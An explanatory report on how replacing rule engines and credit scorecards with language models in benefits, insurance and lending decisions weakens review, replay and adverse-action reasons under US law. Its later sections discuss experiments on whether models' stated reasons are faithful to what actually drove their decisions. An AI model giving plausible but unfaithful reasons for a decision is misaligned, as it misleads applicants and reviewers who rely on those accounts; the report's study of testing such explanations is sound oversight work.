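# What oversight is lost when language models replace rule engines in credit, insurance and benefits decisions

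## How rule engines, scorecards and language models reach a decision

Lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to help decide individual cases, such as whether a person gets a loan, whether an insurer pays for an operation, or whether a household receives help with food. Deciding one person's claim or application under a set of rules is called adjudication. For decades, the software for this work has mostly been rule engines and scorecards. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now coming into use too. The change matters for oversight, meaning the ability of reviewers, regulators, courts and applicants to find out how a decision was made and to correct it when it is wrong.

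A rule engine is software that decides by applying written if-then rules to recorded facts. A policy officer or programmer writes a rule such as "if monthly income is above $2,000, refuse", and the software applies it to every file in the same way. Early rule engines were called "expert systems".

A scorecard is a statistical model that gives points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cutoff. Analysts work out the points from the records of past customers. If ten years at one address earns more points than two, the only justification is that those records show long-settled customers repaying more often. The finished scorecard, though, is a short table that anyone can read.

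A language model is a neural network trained on text. It generates an answer from a prompt, which can include instructions, a policy manual and an applicant's whole file. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. What the network learned in training is stored in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify a single weight that holds a rule such as an income limit.

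### One application, two systems

An invented benefit, a monthly food allowance, has three conditions. Household income may not exceed $2,000 a month. The applicant must have lived in the state for at least six months. Savings may not exceed $3,000, not counting money in an account reserved for funeral costs. Dana Reed, also invented, applies on March 2, 2026 with a pay stub, a lease and a bank statement. The statement lists $2,800 in savings and another $600 in an account labeled "funeral".

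Reed qualifies. But suppose the agency's entry form has a single box for savings, and the clerk adds the two accounts together and types $3,400. The rule engine then produces this record:

| Line | Rule, with date in force | Fact, with its origin | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 income limit, January 1, 2026 | Monthly income $1,850; pay stub, typed by clerk | 1,850 ≤ 2,000 | Pass |
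| 2 | R2 residence, July 1, 2023 | In the state since June 4, 2024; lease, typed by clerk | 20 full months ≥ 6 | Pass |
| 3 | R3 asset limit, January 1, 2026 | Savings $3,400; bank statement, typed by clerk | 3,400 ≤ 3,000 | Fail |
| 4 | R0 approve only if R1, R2 and R3 all pass | Results of lines 1 to 3 | One fail | Refuse |

This is a decision trace, a record of which facts and which rules or points produced a decision. The refusal is wrong, and the trace makes the mistake easy to find because a reviewer can compare the figure on line 3 with the bank statement and see the extra $600. The agency can then pull every other refusal that failed on line 3 and look for funeral accounts there. It can also replay the case, which means running it again on the same system and getting the same result. This works because the same rules applied to the same facts give the same answer, but only if the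 agency has kept the old versions of its rules.

The trace accurately records what the software did with the facts, but it does not show whether the facts were true. Reed's case went wrong at intake, the step that turns forms, letters and records into the facts used to make a decision.

Now the agency gives a language model the policy text and the three documents, and tells it to decide and give reasons. The model could plausibly refuse Reed on the ground that savings of $3,400 are over the limit, even though the income and residence conditions are met. It could also plausibly approve Reed on the ground that the funeral account does not count. The second reply shows the technology's appeal, because a model that works from the documents themselves may pick up a label that the clerk had nowhere to enter. The reply can depend on the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and chance,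 since the software often picks the next word partly at random. An operator can turn the randomness down, but even then identical requests do not always produce identical text.

The refusal cites the same rule and the same figure as the trace. However, the model generated that explanation the same way it generated the verdict, by computing likely next words. No separate component compared 3,400 with 3,000 and logged the result. The explanation is faithful only if the savings figure actually produced the refusal, and a reviewer cannot tell that from the wording alone. Many current models write out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the reviewer more text to check against the file, but that text still comes from the same model.

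The agency and its supplier decide what stays on record. A careful agency keeps the full prompt, the documents, the name and version of the model, the settings, the reply and the time. These items document the input and output well, but none of them corresponds to line 3. The network computes billions of intermediate numbers, which operators normally discard and researchers can so far only partly translate into plain statements. Replaying the decision later also requires the old version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

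### From MYCIN's "why" key to the benefits office

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could interrupt the program to see the reason for a question. In the sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, determining the category of the organism. It then lists three facts already established (the result of a staining test, the organism's rod shape and its oxygen needs) and prints Rule 037, which also needs the doctor's answer. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism.

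The command HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the oxygen needs, it shows Rule 027 and the strength of the evidence. For the staining test, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question where the doctor entered the result.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a record that its designers called a history tree. Each entry listed a goal and the question MYCIN had asked the user or the rules it had tried. For each rule, the entry also recorded whether it had succeeded or why it had failed. To give an explanation, MYCIN translated part of the tree into English and printed it.

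A refused applicant usually wants to know why they were not approved, and the same kind of record shows this. *Explanation*, a short University of Texas at Austin course page on EMYCIN (MYCIN without its medical rules), describes the method. The system takes the rules that could have led to the desired conclusion and reports the first condition that failed. For Reed, that condition is the asset limit.

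MYCIN's designers had to get their rules from medical specialists. Legal rules are easier to obtain because they are already in print. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) showed how closely software could follow a statute. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages without expert legal help. The group, at Imperial College London, used the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs are lists of statements of the form "A if B and C".

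Under the rule for section 1(1), in substance, a person acquires citizenship at birth if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the act came into force and a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. Anyone who knows the act can compare the rule with the section. The program prompted the user for missing facts, answered "why" and "how" questions as MYCIN did, and named the section under which a person was a citizen.

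Writing the rules out also exposed a gap in the law. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the country is a citizen unless someone shows that the conditions for citizenship are not met. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the act made no provision for cases where the parents are found later and turn out not to qualify. Writing rules in logic could help people test legislation before it took effect. This point came up when the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had worked on the act.

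The act does not define phrases such as "good character", so the program carried them through to its answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where the Secretary of State had discretion, the rule included the minister's decision as a condition. The complete act needed roughly 500 rules, of which about 150 ran on the microcomputers of the day, and the group never meant to build a working system. They found that once there were hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring. Readable rules can therefore be hard to maintain, which matters for any benefit whose conditions change every year.

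Working systems spread by simpler means. Fair, Isaac and Company was selling credit scorecards to US lenders by the end of the 1950s, long before anyone spoke of logic programs. In 1986 Sergot and colleagues cited experimental rule-based programs for British welfare regulations, statutory sick pay and personal injury claims. They also noted that decision tables and decision trees, written in ordinary business languages such as Cobol, shared many of the advantages of rules. Much of what insurers and welfare agencies later installed was of this kind, with eligibility conditions, benefit formulas and claim checks inside large administrative programs. Few of these programs had a WHY key. Someone could in principle read the rules, but later failures in Michigan, Arkansas and Australia showed that this did not guarantee anyone had read them.

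### Six questions about any automated decision

Much of the argument about automated decisions is about whether they are "transparent", a word people use to mean several different things. It is more useful to ask what a particular person could check, and six questions cover most of this.

1. Can a reviewer see which rule or factor decided? In Reed's trace it is line 3. A scorecard shows the points for each factor. A language model supplies an account of its own, and the reviewer needs other evidence to know whether the account is true.

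2. Can a reviewer replay the case? For a rule engine this takes the stored facts and the rules in force on the day. For a language model it takes the full prompt, the same model version and the same settings, and may still yield a different answer.

3. Can someone read and test the system before it goes into use? An official can read Reed's three rules in a minute and try them at the boundary, with savings of $3,000 and then $3,001. The weights of a language model are of no use to such a reader. Testing it means running a large set of sample cases and counting errors, and the result is a rate: it cannot rule out an error in the next file.

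4. Can the agency date and attribute each change? A rule has an author and a date in force. The behavior of a language model can shift because a colleague edited the prompt or because the supplier replaced the model, and the agency may not learn of a supplier's change unless its contract requires notice.

5. Can the person learn the true reasons? This is a separate matter from what a reviewer can see. An agency may hold a perfect trace and still send the applicant a letter that says only "not eligible".

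6. Can an appeal correct the error, for this person and for others in the same position? A faulty form or rule treats everyone with a funeral account alike. That multiplies the harm, but it also leaves a pattern that an auditor can search for. A language model may refuse one such applicant and approve the next, and then there is no single fault to repair and no simple way to find the other people affected.

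A rule engine does not guarantee oversight. If an agency overwrites its old rules, it cannot replay last year's cases, and if a vendor treats its rules as a trade secret, reviewers and applicants cannot read them. A language model may also allow some forms of oversight, though much depends on the task it is given.

### How far replacement has gone

When an organization says it uses AI for benefits or credit, the model may be doing very different jobs. It may decide cases, recommend decisions to the person who makes them, read documents such as pay stubs and medical letters to extract facts, or draft a ruling or notice for someone else to approve. In hybrid designs, explicit rules decide and a language model handles intake, rule drafting or explanation. In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, language models mostly read, draft, answer questions and recommend. It is hard to find cases where they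 have fully replaced the system that decides.

The newer credit-scoring models that European banks describe are generally not language models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors and their national counterparts held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits. Such models often combine hundreds of trees, so they are already harder to interpret than a scorecard, and a few of the banks seemed not to fully understand how some of their models reached results. None of the 13 let a model keep learning after deployment, which makes past decisions easier to replay. The paper warns against generalizing from such a small sample, which the supervisors chose from banks that had reported using AI for scoring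 or fraud detection.

Broader figures show high AI use among banks but give little information about who or what makes the decisions. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. These banks use generative AI, which includes language models, mainly for IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists similar uses, including drafting and summarizing documents and running digital assistants for customers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports 54% adoption of AI in credit risk modeling worldwide, including pilots, but that figure covers all kinds of AI.

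Supervisors are nevertheless monitoring whether banks adopt newer forms of AI. EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) asks banks which techniques they use to assess creditworthiness, and the possible answers now include general-purpose AI and "agentic" AI, meaning language models that act with a high degree of autonomy.

EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or assisting underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that only 84 of 957 uses involved AI agents, and that systems designed to support human assessments and decisions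 were common. Internal uses can still do harm, since a system that extracts a diagnosis from a medical report can determine the outcome of a claim.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarizes answers that 93 health insurers gave to 16 American states. For prior authorization, the insurer's consent to a treatment before it takes place, 52 companies reported AI in connection with approvals and 9 in connection with denials in their individual plans. The survey included generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that can also underlie a scorecard, so 52 is not a count of companies using language models. The gap between the two numbers would fit a system in which software approves the clear cases and passes the rest to a person.

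For US public benefits, the evidence comes mainly from announcements and press reports. Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), reported that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and that Florida's lawmakers had included an AI system in the state's 2027 budget to check eligibility for food assistance. Government Executive (2026) described a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that answers caseworkers' policy questions and cites its sources, while the caseworker still decides who is eligible. Of the three, Florida's system sounds closest to making the decision itself, but a "check" could be anything from a flag for a caseworker to a refusal.

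Michigan's health department uses an AI "case reader" to flag discrepancies in food assistance cases before payment, as Michigan Advance reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department said that staff remain responsible for all decisions. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI, which supports both generative models and other machine learning, so the type of model cannot be identified from the platform alone.

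The incentive behind the tool comes from a 2025 federal law that requires states to pay part of the cost of food assistance based on their payment error rates. Wrongful rejections do not count as errors, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by Michigan Advance. States therefore have a strong reason to look for wrong payments but less reason to look for people they wrongly turned away.

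In several of these cases the software takes over reading that people used to do, and any rule engine stays in place. Michigan's staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, and the tool is meant to scan all of them. The Claude tool does what a caseworker would otherwise do with a policy manual. These tools should therefore be compared with human readers, whose work was not very transparent either. The clerk who added Reed's two accounts together recorded only the total. But a reviewer could have asked the clerk about it, and one clerk handles a limited number of files, whereas a model that repeatedly misreads funeral accounts may make the same error in every file in the state. The rule engine would still print its trace. Line 3 would show savings of $3,400 and a correct comparison with the limit, and a reviewer could learn that a language model had supplied the figure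 only from a note of its origin, if the agency kept one.

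## A US credit scorecard and the notice of refusal

Since March 1977, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give a statement of reasons to people they refuse credit. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, along with the right to reasons, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*. Lenders were already using scorecards by then, and scorecards suit this requirement well because the points show where an applicant scored low.

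### How points become reasons

Suppose Dana Reed, whose food allowance claim failed over a funeral account, now applies for a credit card. The lender's scorecard, also invented, gives points for three factors. Card use is the share of existing credit limits that the applicant has borrowed. Account age is the average age of the applicant's credit accounts. Recent inquiries are the recent times lenders checked the applicant's credit report after an application. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 110 points.

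Reed scores 15 for card use, 25 for account age and 20 for recent inquiries. The total is 60, so the lender refuses and has to give its reasons. Some factors carry more points than others, so the lowest score is not necessarily the main reason. A score of 20 could be near the maximum for inquiries but poor for card use. To identify the main reason, the lender needs to compare Reed's scores with those of other applicants.

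The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the act's detailed rules, called Regulation B, with an official commentary. The part on refusals, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons to give an applicant. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

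| Factor | Reed | Average at or just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 15 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| Account age | 25 | 50 | 25 | 58 | 33 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 110 | 50 | 143 | 83 |

Reed's main problem is account age when the comparison is with people who barely passed, and card use when it is with everyone. Both answers are correct, and the commentary allows either, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results.

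The lender then turns the factors into reason codes, short standard statements such as "average age of accounts" or "proportion of credit limits in use". Their order can matter to Reed, who could pay down a card within months but can only wait for an account to get older. With a three-factor scorecard, the letter would probably mention both. With fifteen factors and room for only four in the letter, the choice of method could decide whether a factor appears.

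But the lender could not tell Reed that recent inquiries were the main reason, because both methods ranked them last by a wide margin.

### What the letter must contain

A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms of existing credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to send it. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the notice and the reasons orally. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

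The reasons must be specific. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low, so it would break the rule if it told Reed only "you scored 60 and we require 110".

The commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". If a scorecard produced the refusal, the lender can name only factors on the scorecard and cannot leave out any that was a principal reason, even one that looks irrelevant to the applicant. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". The agency requires no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

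Under these rules, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Reed's letter could list "average age of accounts" without giving the points, the cutoff or the age that the lender had on record. If the lender had recorded the wrong age, Reed could not tell from the letter.

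The commentary also covers the many lenders that combine a scorecard with other checks. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer refuses the application after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score is borderline and the officer's review decides the case, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that sent its borderline cases to a language model would therefore have to work out what the model relied on, as well as what the scorecard counted.

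### The credit report and the lender's files

Reed's account ages and inquiries probably came from a credit report, so a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would also apply. This law also requires notices in insurance and employment, but only for consumer transactions, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook.

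If the lender relied on a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. It can list up to four factors, or five if inquiries are among them, and must order them by their effect on the score. The Federal Reserve Board added the score disclosures to the model notices in 2011, so one letter can satisfy both laws.

Key factors explain the score, which may have little to do with the refusal. Suppose Reed has a good score, but the lender refuses because Reed's income would not cover the payments. The key factors would explain why the score was not higher, and Reed would learn nothing about the income problem. This is why, under the commentary, a lender cannot substitute key factors for the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

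Under the credit reporting rules, a refused borrower's rights also depend on where the lender got the information, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. If the lender buys Reed's rental history from a reporting agency, Reed can get a copy and dispute mistakes. If Reed uploads bank statements and a language model picks out the rent payments, the lender may owe only the ordinary statement of reasons. Reading documents is one of the most common uses of language models in finance, so this gap in borrowers' rights could grow.

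The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the lender to keep its records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit. These records include the application, the notice, the reasons and any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender that decides mechanically from typed-in data can keep only the data it entered, which for Reed is three values. Anyone who has those values, the scorecard and the table of averages can work out the decision and the reasons again.

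A lender using a language model could enter Reed's whole file. It would have to keep those documents, and arguably the prompt too if the prompt contained the lending policy. But the retention rule does not mention the software that made the decision. The lender could keep every required document for 25 months and still be unable to rerun Reed's case if its supplier had withdrawn the model.

### How much reason codes ever explained

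Critics doubted reason codes well before lenders were considering language models. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) argued that the reasons in credit notices rest on assumptions that often fail, as do counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have led to a different decision. Both kinds of explanation include only a few of the factors behind a decision.

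One assumption is that a factor corresponds to an action the person can take. Reed cannot make an account older. Opening another card would reduce the share of credit limits in use, but the application would add an inquiry and the new account would lower the average age. Another assumption is that statistics about other applicants are enough to put the factors on a common scale. A shortfall of 40 points on card use and 33 on account age does not show which is harder to fix. A third assumption is that the model will stay the same while the person works on the problem, but lenders revise their scorecards. Finally, the lender chooses which factors to mention.

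The scorecard example supports the critics. If Reed spends two years working on the top two reasons and reaches the average of barely approved applicants on both, the new total is 35 + 50 + 20 = 105, and the lender refuses again. Reason codes do not necessarily give applicants recourse, meaning a change that would turn the refusal into an approval, although many people who receive the letter probably assume they do.

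The problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, told the CFPB about an online lender that claimed to have more than ten thousand potential data variables on each customer. A notice that lists four reasons can cover very little of a model that uses even a small fraction of those variables.

The best defense of reason codes is that they can be checked. With Reed's points, the scorecard and the averages, a bank examiner could redo the table above in a few minutes and prove that a stated reason was false. This defense seems right, but it applies only to people with access to all three. Reed never sees the averages, and lenders tend to treat scorecards as trade secrets, so in practice Reed depends on an examiner with the time and inclination to check.

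More complex statistical models keep part of this advantage. Analysts often explain them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. On a scorecard, where the points add up, a factor's Shapley value measured against all applicants is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average. For Reed, these values are −40, −33 and −10, the same figures as the commentary's second method.

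The division becomes less natural when factors interact. A model might take off 30 points only if an applicant has both heavy card use and young accounts. Neither factor lowers the score by itself, so any split of the 30 points between them is a convention. Shapley values assign 15 points to each when the applicant is compared with one who has neither problem. Another analyst can at least repeat the calculation and get the same result.

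A language model that reads Reed's file has no fixed list of factors that each account for part of the result. It may respond to a number, a job title, the tone of a letter or the order of the pages. A tester can remove a sentence and see whether the answer changes, and researchers have run similar experiments on the reasons that models write. But a lender cannot produce a table like Reed's by subtraction, and it would need separate evidence to support any reasons the model writes.

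### Scoring system or "judgmental" system

Regulation B divides methods of judging creditworthiness into two classes. The first consists of scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, as the CFPB defines the class, a system must meet four conditions:

- It rests on data from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonably recent period.
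- Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

Everything else is a "judgmental system". The obvious example is a loan officer reading a file.

A general-purpose language model that reads an application and outputs "refuse" would probably count as judgmental. Its developers trained it to predict text, mostly on material unrelated to loan repayment, so it seems to fail the first two conditions. A lender could bring the model closer to meeting them by having it score thousands of past applicants and comparing the scores with what those people repaid. Further training on the lender's own loan records would bring it closer still. But Regulation B and its commentary do not mention language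 models, so a court or regulator might reject this reading.

The label affects how the lender can use age. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a qualifying scorecard to give points for age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favored younger group. A lender using a judgmental system cannot refuse someone because of age and can consider age only when assessing something else about the applicant, such as whether someone about to retire will have enough income to finish repaying the loan.

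A loan officer can explain how age affected a decision, though not always truthfully. The file given to a language model may include a date of birth, a graduation year and a pension letter. The lender would have to show that the model used these only in the permitted way, which would require knowing what produced the answer. The lender could delete the date of birth, but the pension letter is harder to remove because it also shows the income the lender needs to assess.

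The label also affects how the lender finds its reasons. In a judgmental system, they must relate to factors in the record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If the model decides alone, there is no such person. If an officer approves the model's recommendation after reading a one-page summary, the officer may have reviewed none of the record behind it. The commentary gives no method for calculating reasons in judgmental systems, presumably because a lender could ask the officer. Under either label, the lender must still describe accurately the factors it considered, but a lender using a language model has no recognized method for doing so.

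The third difference is that Regulation B requires lenders to revalidate scorecards but not judgmental systems. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests checking how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on their payments, or whether recent applicants still resemble the people on whom the lender validated the scorecard. Exempting a loan officer is reasonable, because human judgment is hard to validate statistically. If the exemption also covered language models, software deciding thousands of cases would undergo fewer statistical checks under this regulation than a three-line scorecard, although bank supervisors have separate guidance on testing models.

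A lender can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to read documents and letting the scorecard decide. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scorecard, as before. The lender should probably still revalidate the scorecard, because it tested the scorecard on facts that clerks entered, and a model may record the same documents differently.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what stayed

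In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022 and in place for three years, the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit whatever technology they use, even if their algorithm is too complex for them to explain.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that ticking the nearest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample notices does not protect them if that reason is vague or inaccurate. If a lender using an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of store or the goods.

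The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The legal duty did not change, because the circulars were statements of policy and created no obligations for lenders. The act still requires specific reasons, the commentary still requires accurate ones, and neither contains an exception for models that are too complex to explain.

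Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's worked examples, which matter most in borderline cases. It is again debatable whether "insufficient projected income" is an accurate reason to give an applicant who was refused for being a musician. The withdrawal may also be a sign that the agency is less interested in pursuing such cases.

### Checking outcomes instead of reasons

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognized a way to challenge a lending system without knowing the reasons for its decisions. Under the "effects test", or disparate impact, a practice could be unlawful if it was neutral on its face but disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender could not justify it. An investigator could start by comparing approval rates between groups, which works as well on a system that nobody can read as it does on a scorecard.

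The CFPB (2025) proposed changes to the rules on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but not to those on notices of refusal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the agency published the final rule in substantially the same form on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21.

Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for the effects test. Using a neutral factor breaks the rule only if the factor is a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. The CFPB's earlier commentary warned that neutral factors in scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test, but the current version omits this warning.

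Intention is easier to look for when a person chose the factors. If a lender's analysts add "college attended" to a scorecard, an investigator can read their emails and ask them why. A language model may give weight to an applicant's college without anyone having chosen that factor or knowing that it is used. The Consumer Federation of America opposed the proposal partly for this reason, warning that a test limited to unequal treatment may not be adequate for complex underwriting systems. The loss therefore seems greatest for the systems whose reasons are hardest to check.

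The CFPB defends the change on legal grounds, arguing that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination. This argument may prevail. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, notes that the act lacks the wording that typically supports disparate impact claims, and says the Supreme Court might agree with the agency.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C. on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Unless a court sets the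 rule aside, lenders must follow the new version.

Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

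Colorado's approach is closer to the notice of refusal. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. This would fill a long-standing gap in the federal notice, which can name a factor without giving the figure behind it. If a language model misread Reed's pay stub, Reed could see the wrong income and have it corrected, but the data alone would not show whether that income caused the refusal.

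## Experiments on whether language models give the true reasons

Suppose a language model refuses Dana Reed's food allowance claim and gives savings of $3,400 as the reason. A tester can check whether that figure led to the refusal by changing it to $2,400, leaving the rest of the file the same and running the case again. If the model now approves the claim, the savings figure mattered, but if it refuses again, the stated reason is in doubt.

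This is the basic test of whether an explanation is faithful. A tester can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as Reed's first name. If the decision changes, the explanation is incomplete.

Researchers have examined language models in three roles: putting another model's calculated reasons into prose, inferring another model's reasons from the applicant's file, and explaining their own decisions. The results are much better for the first role than for the other two.

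### Two tests that can disagree

Changing one factor at a time can mislead. If a file contains a bankruptcy and an eviction, and either would be enough for a refusal, removing the bankruptcy changes nothing, even though it was a real reason. Researchers therefore often use two measures, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Sufficiency measures whether the cited factors would have been enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures how far the decision depended on them. Both use P, the probability that the model assigns to the decision it made:

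- Sufficiency = P(all factors) − P(cited factors only)
- Comprehensiveness = P(all factors) − P(all factors except the cited ones)

A good explanation scores low on sufficiency, because the probability stays high with the cited factors alone, and high on comprehensiveness, because the probability falls sharply without them. An explanation that cites only the bankruptcy would get a perfect score for sufficiency but zero, the worst score, for comprehensiveness.

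*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a constructed case in which the two measures rank explanations in opposite orders. The table uses the paper's numbers, rescaled to probabilities, with invented names for the factors. A model refuses an applicant with probability 1.00 based on card use, account age, recent inquiries and missed payments. Each explanation cites two of these four factors.

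| Reasons cited | P with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | P without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age, recent inquiries | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Recent inquiries, missed payments | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The first explanation scores higher on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong, because they test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the listed factors were enough for the refusal, and comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on them. A list of reasons could mean either. They conclude that the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose.

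US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons but doesn't name a test of accuracy, so a lender could pick whichever test its notices pass. An auditor would need to know which test the lender used and why.

### How one bank's researchers choose reasons

Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups a model's inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It switches the factors in the reference profile one by one to the applicant's values and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. The increase can depend on the order of the switches, so the procedure averages it over every possible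 order. The average for each factor is its Shapley value, and the notice names the factors with the largest values.

The results depend on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favor one close to the approval cutoff, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. This resembles the first method in the CFPB's commentary, which uses applicants who barely passed. The bank's researchers allow such a profile, but their example uses a favorable one, at the 75th percentile of each input.

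Shapley values split a joint effect between the factors that produce it, so a notice that lists only the largest factors can omit both. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the file. Credit history and card use are assigned 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But lowering card use alone would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed problems. If the card-use figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

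Ranking each factor by what would happen if the applicant fixed it alone is an alternative, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Fixing only one would change nothing, so both would score zero and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases.

### Putting calculated reasons into prose

Once a lender has calculated its reasons for a decision, a language model can turn them into a letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested the simplest version of this task, which is copying. They gave three commercial models a ranked list of the factors behind a credit prediction and told them to return it as a list. They found one error in 3,000 outputs, where a model changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of a factor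 about late payments.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for 100 refused applicants. The applications came from German Credit, a widely used set of loan records from the 1970s, and a conventional statistical model made the predictions. Each prompt contained the applicant's details and the three most influential factors, with a Shapley value showing how strongly each factor counted for or against the applicant.

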